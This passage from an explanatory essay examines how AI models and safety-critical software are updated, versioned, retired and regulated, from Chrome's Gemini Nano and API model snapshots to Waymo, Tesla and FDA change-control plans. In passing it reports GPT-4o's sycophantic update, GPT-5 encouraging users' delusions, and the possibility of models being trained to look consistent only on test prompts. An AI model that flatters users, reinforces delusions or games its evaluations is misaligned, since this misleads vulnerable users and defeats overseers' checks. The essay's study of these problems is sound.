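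He also objected on environmental grounds, estimating that sending the file to 500 million computers would emit the equivalent of about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google doesn't publish how many computers receive the model, so the total is a guess, but computers have to download the model again for every new version.

### Google's reply

Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. It said the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers "without sending your data to the cloud", and that Chrome removes the model if the computer is low on resources. In February 2026, Google began rolling out a setting that lets users turn the model off. Turning it off deletes the file and stops further downloads, although Malwarebytes mentions reports of files returning after a browser update.

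Engadget noted that Hanff seemed to have missed this setting. Hanff answered on That Privacy Guy that the law requires people to opt in, so an opt-out is not enough. He also said the setting had appeared only after Chrome installed the model. His evidence was that one rollout switch controlled both the download and the settings page. Google's account could still be true, since a gradual rollout that began in February might not reach a particular profile until April.

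The next day, Hanff reported that Google had shortened the description of the setting, removing the promise that Chrome's on-device AI models ran "without sending your data to Google servers". Hanff suggested that the promise had been false, that it was about to become false, or that Google's lawyers didn't want to defend it.

The way scam detection works may explain the change. The local model examines a suspicious page for signs of a scam, such as a browser function that captures the keyboard. Chrome then sends those signs, which are derived from the page, to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, which judges whether the page is likely to be a scam (The Hacker News, 2025). If this was the reason, the new description is more accurate, but Google should have told people who had relied on the old one.

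### Whether accepting fixes means accepting a model

Someone who leaves automatic updates on has not meaningfully agreed to install a language model. Unlike a fix for a memory error, Gemini Nano adds new functions and takes up a lot of disk space, so Google needs a separate justification for it.

Scam detection is part of that justification. When Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) announced it for Chrome 137, they described fake technical support pages that fill the screen and frighten people into paying for help they don't need. People can't know in advance that they will meet such a page, so many who need the protection would probably never install it themselves. But the same model also runs a writing assistant and answers requests from websites, and a person could easily want scam protection without either of those.

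Chrome's updates have always brought new features as well as fixes, and few people expect to approve each one. But browser makers have sometimes waited for users to request a component. Edge's updater, for example, sent the 13-megabyte Flash plug-in only to people who already had it or asked for it. Hanff proposes that Chrome similarly download Gemini Nano, with the user's agreement, when they first try a feature that needs it. That would work well for the writing assistant but badly for scam detection, which has to be running before the user knows there is a problem. For scam detection, Google could install the model by default but show a clear notice with an off switch.

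Companies already have finer control than individuals. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026) lists one policy that blocks the model's download and another that stops websites from using the model but leaves other on-device features available. Google could give individuals the second option too, so they could refuse the new features without losing scam protection.

### What websites can rely on

In May 2026, with Chrome 148, Google opened Gemini Nano to websites in general through the Prompt API, which lets a page send the model a request in ordinary language. Suppose a craft forum uses it to decide whether each new post is about pottery. The site can require the answer to be "true" or "false", and Chrome will enforce that format. After a model update, the format will stay the same, but the new model may classify some posts differently.

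The forum can't keep the old model. In *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, Ellis (2025) asked Google about keeping an older model because one of his teaching pages still worked with a roughly five-year-old version of TensorFlow.js, a machine learning library. A web page can specify the exact version of a library it wants, but Thomas Steiner of Google replied that there was no way to keep using an older version of the built-in model. Chrome also deliberately hides the model's version from websites, although developers can look it up by hand on an internal page of their own browser.

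Reilly Grant, who works on the Prompt API, summed up the policy on Chromium's developer list as "The browser picks the model." If every site chose its own model, users would have to download and store many large files. Grant also worried that sites able to see the model's version would check for particular models instead of the abilities they need, as many sites already do with browser names.

Even if Gemini Nano stayed at one version, a site would not behave the same for everyone, because Chrome gives different computers different sizes of the model and Edge uses a Microsoft model. Cáceres (2025), commenting for the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, warned that developers who don't know which model is in use will often be unable to reproduce errors. In its description of the API, Google disclaimed any guarantee of quality or stability.

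On 30 April 2026, Alex Russell raised similar concerns on behalf of Microsoft's Edge team. In 2014, while at Google, he had argued for disconnecting systems that couldn't update themselves. He now warned that a model without versions was likely to break applications that depended on it for their main functions, and suggested returning the API to a limited trial. Rick Byers (2026) replied that Chrome 148 had already begun reaching stable users. Google could still turn the feature off quickly by remote shutdown, but Byers said that developers generally reserve this for emergencies at that stage, and that testers had not been running Chrome with the feature off, so the effects of a shutdown were untested.

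Mozilla opposes the API. According to CyberInsider, Mozilla engineer Jake Archibald objects that developers naturally fit their prompts to the quirks of one model. If many sites do this with Gemini Nano, other browsers may have to imitate it, and any replacement could break those sites. Google would then have a reason to delay a better or safer model. Byers said he personally supported breaking some sites when necessary to prevent this kind of dependence.

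A developer who needs a stable model can have the site download its own, but visitors then have to wait for a large file. The developer also becomes responsible for replacing the model if someone finds a fault.

Developers get some warning of larger changes. In June 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) found a switch in Chrome Canary for running the built-in AI functions on a different model, Gemma 4, and Google's invitation to developers to try it. PiunikaWeb couldn't confirm that the switch worked yet. Testing a site with a new model is harder than testing it against Chrome's new cookie rules, because the model may do well on every example the developer tries and badly on what visitors write. With the cookie rules, developers only had to check whether the browser sent a cookie.

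### Open weights have no updater

Gemma 4 is an *open-weight* model, which means Google publishes its weights for anyone to download. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes it as the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano. If Google found a dangerous fault in this family of models, Chrome could automatically replace the built-in model on users' computers, but Google could not replace the copies people had downloaded.

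The developer of an open-weight model could publish corrected weights, but everyone with a copy would have to hear about them and decide to switch. Many might have good reasons to wait, because people often train an open model further for their own purposes, and that work doesn't carry over automatically. Chrome has the same problem on a small scale. Some of its features use added LoRA weights, and every new version of Gemini Nano requires a new set, which Google supplies. With an open-weight model, everyone who has adapted the old version has to repeat the work and test the result.

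Withdrawing a model is no more effective. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which was required before release. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and some put copies back online, as the licence allowed. The skipped test doesn't show that the model was dangerous, but if Microsoft had later found that it was, the copies would still have been available.

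A developer of open weights therefore has to find serious faults before release, whereas a company that hosts its own model can still correct them afterwards. A staged rollout offers little protection, since one early user can pass the weights on to everyone else. Safety classifiers and system prompts don't help much either, because the person running the model can leave them out.

Developers who put an open-weight model into a product can still update it. A company that runs the model on its servers can replace it for all its customers at once, and an app that includes the model can download a new version, as Chrome would with Gemma 4. But vendors can't push updates to people who run the weights themselves, and some people chose to run them for exactly that reason.

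People who download an open-weight model have a copy that doesn't change unless they change it. A researcher can repeat an experiment on identical weights years later. That was impossible with one version of GPT-5, which went from encouraging delusions to mostly resisting them while keeping the same name. A business can test a model once and rely on the result as long as it keeps the same weights, settings and software. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, the people who protested against losing it could have kept using it, but so could people whose delusions it was reinforcing.

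## Dated model versions and the public record of changes

Most companies that build AI into their products pay to use a hosted model through its developer's API rather than running the weights themselves. A snapshot is the closest they can get to a permanent copy. If they use an alias instead, the provider decides when they move to a newer model.

### What each choice costs

Suppose two companies sell software that picks out the deadlines in a tenant's lease. One uses an alias and the other a snapshot. The provider then retrains the model so that it stops inventing deadlines. The first company's customers get the improvement automatically that day. But if the new model also puts a sentence before its list of dates, and the software expects only dates, the product breaks that day too. The second company gets neither the improvement nor the fault until it switches to the new model.

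Someone who uses an alias such as `chat-latest` may learn of a change only after it has happened. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models behind that alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Each entry gives the date but does not describe how the model's behaviour has changed, and each recommends another model for finished products.

A snapshot has its own patch gap, which lasts from the release of better weights until the customer moves to them. Apps that used GPT-4o's November 2024 snapshot should have avoided the sycophantic update of April 2025, but they also missed any later safety training. OpenAI plans to keep that snapshot running until 14 January 2027, so some people may be using model weights more than two years old in an app that doesn't tell them.

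### When the snapshot is retired

Customers can put off a new model only for as long as the provider keeps the old one running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It makes an exception if "safety or compliance concerns" require a faster timeline. A company that has trained its own version of an OpenAI model loses that version when the original shuts down.

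OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o's two remaining dated snapshots on 14 October 2026 with only three months' notice. It gave the same notice for GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter period in its list of retirements, and a thread on its developer forum includes a complaint that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, but an older copy promised at least six months. Anthropic retires models to free up computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to models they are studying. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but until it does, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on a retired Claude model.

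Google sometimes sends requests for a retired model to a newer one. Google's guide to its model names says that stable models "usually don't change" and gives `gemini-3.5-flash` as an example. On 8 October 2026, less than five months after releasing that model, Google began routing all requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It also routed all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, to version 3.8. Its public changelog contains no earlier warning of either change, though Google may have emailed customers. By contrast, it promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias.

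| Provider | Notice promised | A recent case | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 5 June to 5 August 2026 | They fail |
| Google | Two weeks for previews and "latest" aliases | Gemini 4 Argon: 1 to 15 December 2026 | Google sends them to Gemini 4 Carbon |

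According to the notice about Gemini 4 Argon, as copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, existing integrations will keep working because both models accept requests in the same form. The shared format means the lease company's software can still connect to the new model, but it is no evidence that the new model will find the right deadlines.

An error is at least obvious, because the product stops and somebody investigates. Redirection avoids the outage, but the product may run for months on a model its owner has never tested. Redirection suits a recipe app, while an app that checks medicine doses should probably stop.

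Microsoft lets customers make this decision in advance when they use OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. A standard deployment can upgrade to each new default version, upgrade only when its current version is retired, or never upgrade and stop working at retirement. CrowdStrike gave its customers a similar choice after the 2024 outage. Letting customers choose seems better than a single rule for everyone, as long as the provider can override their choice when a model turns out to be dangerous.

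### What can still change under a fixed name

A snapshot's weights don't change, but the provider can still change the system around them, including the router and the safety classifiers. Anthropic tells developers that if they notice unexpected behaviour from a snapshot, the most likely cause is a change to this infrastructure.

On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its system prepared images for the two models, but kept the models' names the same. The bug had made them worse at understanding pictures. OpenAI recommended that developers who used images rerun their tests, because earlier results no longer applied to the updated service.

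With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced separate monitoring that checks for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent, and can stop a conversation for review. A provider can improve such monitors and classifiers without replacing the model, so customers who keep an old snapshot can still get some safety fixes, though not those that require retraining.

A model's behavior can also depend on which company hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Azure by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same version of GPT-5 can behave differently on each. Hosts also store weights at different numerical precisions to save memory, which can change the model's answers. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

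Retirement dates also differ between platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. If Anthropic had retired the model because of a safety fault, the faulty model would have remained available through Amazon.

### Ten models called deepseek-chat

A developer can change a model without changing its name. According to the *Change Log* of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the name `deepseek-chat` referred to ten successive releases between May 2024 and December 2025.

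| Date | Model behind `deepseek-chat` |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

Two of these changes came a week apart. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name at another model, V4 Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

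These updates were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because DeepSeek published a version and a date for each. A researcher with a result from October 2025 can look up which model produced it. But across the ten entries, DeepSeek mostly listed higher benchmark scores and other improvements. It never mentioned a change in what the model refuses to do, so a company that relied on those refusals would have had to test them again after each update.

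A version number in a name doesn't guarantee that the model behind it stays the same either. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview model behind `deepseek-v4-flash` with one that had new post-training. Six weeks later, it began sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

### How well providers document their models

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. Four separate questions apply to seven hosts, which run models, often from several developers, for customers.

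One person scored all the providers, using public documents and ordinary API access. The evidence fills more than 270 rows, each with a source, a date and a quotation, and includes archived pages from up to a year earlier. When no provider met a criterion, the team searched again for one that did. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed.

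| What an outsider could find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a name that stays fixed | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |
| A central list matching aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
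| A way to match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 points. OpenAI had the most points, with 23 out of 37, but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Meta came last with 8, partly because its API was not fully open during the study.

Eight providers kept a changelog, but the changelogs covered launches and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) described changes in the behaviour of individual versions, and two pointed out changes relevant to safety. None of the seven providers with a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

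OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes safety tests of `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking`, but doesn't say which dated snapshot the company tested. A developer who selects `gpt-5-2025-08-07` through the API therefore has no public way to confirm that the results apply to that version.

Anthropic is the one provider that names the version tested. It reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran evaluations on the final released snapshot. Some results for dangerous abilities, though, are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but these scores don't describe the model that customers use.

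Of the six providers that failed the benchmarking question, only Cohere explicitly restricts benchmarking in its terms. The other five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, prohibit using their services to build competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall consider broad enough to discourage testing. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But firms such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI openly publish tests of these companies' models, so the clauses have not stopped independent testing in general.

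*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a second audit, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reached much the same result. It reviewed the public documents of seven developers and six hosts. None gave outsiders all that they need to connect a safety evaluation to the system in use: the version tested, the version now served, and which changes lead to new tests.

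The ICML audit also tested some deployed models. Behaviour varied between services that offered DeepSeek V3, between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated tests with settings meant to remove randomness. Some models steered risky requests somewhere safer, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. The audit could not establish what caused these differences, because no public record tied the systems to a specific tested version.

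Neither audit shows that a provider secretly substituted a worse model for one it had tested. A zero on the scorecard means outsiders couldn't find the evidence, so a provider may keep excellent internal records and still score zero.

### What Chrome's record has that AI records lack

A researcher can install a version of Chrome and check the program itself against Google's list of fixes. The provider of a hosted model can publish a version name and a list of changes, but outsiders can't examine the model, because the weights stay on the provider's computers.

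OpenAI's entry about the image bug is one of the better attempts at an equivalent. In it, OpenAI names the two models, explains what was wrong and advises customers what to retest. But OpenAI did not introduce a new version name, so tests from 24 and 26 September can carry the same label even though the system changed in between.

Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies them more exactly by labeling each deployment with a *content hash*, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight would produce a different code. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who recorded the hash can return to that version later. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host with an equivalent system, but they gave Replicate three points out of four, the same score as five hosts without content hashes.

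A closed model could have a hash too, because publishing the hash doesn't reveal the weights. OpenAI could print the tested model's hash in a system card and return the current model's hash with each answer. Ordinary customers would have to trust the reported hash because they can't see the weights, but an auditor with access to the company's computers could check it. A hash of the weights also wouldn't reveal a new system prompt or classifier, so those would need their own identifiers. And it wouldn't show whether a change matters, since a trivial edit to the weights changes the hash just as a complete retraining does.

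### How much to reveal about a safety fix

Google keeps the details of a serious bug private while people update Chrome. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to wait for users to update, but still has two reasons for secrecy. A fix for a jailbreak rarely blocks every variation, so someone who knows exactly which prompts the developer trained against knows where to start looking for variations that still work. The same weakness may also exist in other models, including open-weight ones whose downloaded copies nobody can update remotely.

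These are good reasons to withhold the prompts, any dangerous information they produced, and the score at which a classifier blocks a request, but not to hide that a change took place. A developer can publish the date, the component, the affected models and the likely effect on ordinary users without helping attackers much. Anthropic came close to this with its August 2026 announcement about Fable 5's biology classifier, but it went too far in hiding its limits on answers about AI development.

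Even the announcement could be harmful, for example if criminals are using a jailbreak and don't yet know that the developer has noticed. The developer could then delay the entry for a few days and publish it with the date of the fix, so that researchers could still work out which of their tests came before it.

### When a change should lead to disclosure or new tests

Regulators often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own consequence.

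Under a *capability trigger*, a provider would have to repeat the full safety evaluation whenever an update moves benchmark results past a set threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses, or gives it a new dangerous ability.

Under a *drift trigger*, a provider would have to update its documentation when a model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount while the model's name stays the same. The trigger should detect changes like the reversal in GPT-5's responses to delusional users between August and October 2025, if the prompts include long conversations with such users.

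A *component trigger* would require the provider to log, within a fixed time, any change to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the router or the amount of computation allowed for an answer. This is the simplest trigger because it requires no measurement. It would have covered all the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, provided the definition of a component included the software that manages the conversation.

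Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and setting real ones would be hard. If the drift threshold is too low, random variation will trigger it. Kaplan's practice of testing an unchanged model twice would help show how much variation is normal. If the threshold is too high, a provider could make ten small updates, each just below it, and end up with a very different model. Comparing each new version with the last fully evaluated one, rather than the one just before it, would prevent this.

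Providers could also train their models to behave consistently on the test prompts while their behavior on other prompts changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research or auditing, because a record of changes is much less useful if nobody is allowed to check it.

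*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, also from ICML, presents a proof that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after a later update. This supports repeating the tests after each change to the weights, even if the model passed them before. However, the cost of a full evaluation every time is a good argument for using the lighter drift test between full evaluations.

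Logging every component change would be cheaper but could bury important changes among trivial ones. A useful log would let readers filter by model and component, and would mark changes that affect safety. Providers may still resist because the rules would cost money and limit quick changes. Other industries, including medical device manufacturing, already work under such rules.

### Testing a new version before accepting it

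A provider can't know that a lease company's software expects only dates. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore proposes that customers write down their requirements for a model and test every new version against them.

The method starts with a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. For a model that writes code, the contract might specify that more than 95% of database functions pass their tests, all structured output follows the required format, and no code fails a security check. The customer groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately, so that better database code can't compensate for a security hole. If any group falls short, a "compatibility gate" blocks the new version until someone reviews it. The customer may then rewrite a prompt, change the surrounding software or keep using a fallback.

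Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times through the chat website. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python. A person could easily work around either problem, but a program that requires a particular format might fail.

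One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a security-related test the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. With so few runs, ordinary randomness is at least as likely. The chat website gave them no fixed version identifier and no way to control the settings, so they couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

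A reliable gate would need many more runs. A model that succeeds 80% of the time will pass five tests in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 95%, a customer would need 59 passes without a failure. At the same confidence, 300 answers without a security fault would only rule out a fault rate above about 1%. Large companies can run this many tests, but a small one may have to concentrate on the few failures that would hurt its users most.

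A gate also works only if the customer can keep the old version while the tests run. Customers can keep a snapshot from OpenAI or Anthropic until its retirement date. With an alias, the customer's users get the new model before the customer has tested it. The same happens when Google redirects a retired name, unless the customer tests the replacement beforehand. Customers who choose a snapshot still need to repeat their tests periodically, because the provider can change a classifier without changing the snapshot's name.

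### What the law requires after a modification

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't specify how much such a model has to change before the provider must evaluate it again.

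Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original. Abraham and Bucknall object that a threshold based on computing power applies mainly to further training and leaves out many other changes. A new system prompt requires no training but can change a chatbot's behaviour drastically, as Grok's users found in July 2025.

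The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is broader. Signatories with systemic-risk models must update their safety report if a change materially undermines their earlier argument that the risks were acceptable. The code's examples of such changes include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new risk assessment before release. But the report goes to the Commission's AI Office, so customers and outside researchers may never see it. The company is also the first to judge whether a change is material.

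California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts more emphasis on public disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later training. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

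SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification either. It requires the larger developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could set that threshold high enough to exclude most updates, including one that makes a chatbot more flattering, but outsiders could compare the published threshold with the updates the company later releases.

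## Updates under a regulator: robotaxis and medical devices

Makers of robotaxis and medical devices also update learning systems that people are already using, but under a regulator. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. NHTSA investigates faults and can demand a recall, but it doesn't approve driving software before it goes on the road. A software recall often means an update over a mobile connection. The FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale, and a significant change to one of these normally needs a new review.

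### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a defect.

Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of its way. The fault came from an old feature combined with a new prediction method, so a test of either one alone could easily have missed it.

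Waymo detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the bus. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a flashing school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case.

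*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that NHTSA had already opened an inquiry on 17 October because of media reports. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. Axios reports in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo considered its fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

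The recall put the cause, the dates and the number of vehicles on the public record, along with a remedy that NHTSA could later check. It didn't change any of the cars, because all of them had already been running the new software for three weeks.

### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Five happened after Waymo said updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report's coverage of the district's letter to the company. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix.

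The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

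The November fix dealt with cars that moved off because they seemed to be in the way. In January, according to the NTSB, the car stopped, asked for help and acted on a wrong answer. A perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented that. The school district counted every car that passed its buses, whatever the reason, but Waymo had repaired only one cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo cars. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

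Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and roughly 37 weeks of school then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. If Waymo was also driving more miles near schools by then, the drop per mile would be even larger. The fix could therefore have helped a good deal, but it didn't end the violations.

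Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing vehicles, but a violation involving a bus without them might go unrecorded.

Another of Waymo's fixes had a similar history. In spring 2026 the company restricted freeway driving because of problems around construction zones. NHTSA's record of that recall shows that Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped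 freeway trips nationwide. Waymo's new recall covers 4,488 cars and has no final fix yet.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's customers own their cars, and a human driver shares the driving with the software. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 Tesla crashes. The agency set aside about half, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or too little data, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. The agency concluded that Autopilot gave drivers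 a lot of confidence and did too little to keep them attentive. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. Its update enlarged the warnings on some models, tightened the checks on drivers' attention in certain situations and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is slightly above the 97% that Chrome's updater reached in the 2009 study, though Tesla had two years instead of three weeks.

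An installation figure shows only that cars received the software. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives crashes in updated cars as one reason. The agency already knew of 20 such crashes, which its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), sorts into the same three groups as before: nine frontal collisions, six crashes on slippery roads and five after an accidental steering override.

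Tesla had a remedy for that last group. Normally, if a driver turns the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switches off but cruise control keeps running, so the driver may not notice that the car has stopped steering itself. The recall added an option that switches off both, which noticeably slows the car. But Tesla left the option off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers who turned it on could also turn it off again, even while driving, so a car could count as repaired with the option off.

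NHTSA's engineers also covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". The camera test supports him only in part, because the letter doesn't include results with the camera uncovered.

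Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed either. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, which would let it compare crashes per mile. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. Even with these figures, it would be hard to tell how much of any fall in crashes was due to the recall, because Tesla had released other updates outside it, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and had later adjusted the sensitivity of one of the attention checks.

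NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. Incident counts have helped Tesla in other cases. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency closed an inquiry into a feature that moves the car by remote control. Tesla had sent out several updates, and the incidents were few and minor. NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in July for a similar reason, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In March, however, the agency had moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, to a stage that typically comes before a recall.

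### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

Software that analyses medical images can improve with more training data, but manufacturers would rarely retrain it if they had to apply to the FDA each time. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application for a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

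Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, these plans for AI devices should have three parts. The first describes a limited number of planned changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The second part is the modification protocol, which describes, for each change, where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. The manufacturer sets the pass mark before it trains the new version. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

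The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the device will work worse for some patient groups. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 probably came from a combination of changes.

The FDA has used the example of software that warns hospital staff when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. If the plan covers it, the manufacturer may retrain the software to give fewer false alarms while still catching as many real emergencies. If the retrained software can predict trouble 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan didn't include it.

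The manufacturer should disclose the plan to users in the device's labelling, including that updates may change how the device performs. After an update, the manufacturer revises the labelling to describe what changed and how well the current version works. The FDA also expects a public summary of the plan, with the planned changes and performance requirements, so a hospital can check how a device may change before buying it.

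### An ultrasound guide as a worked example

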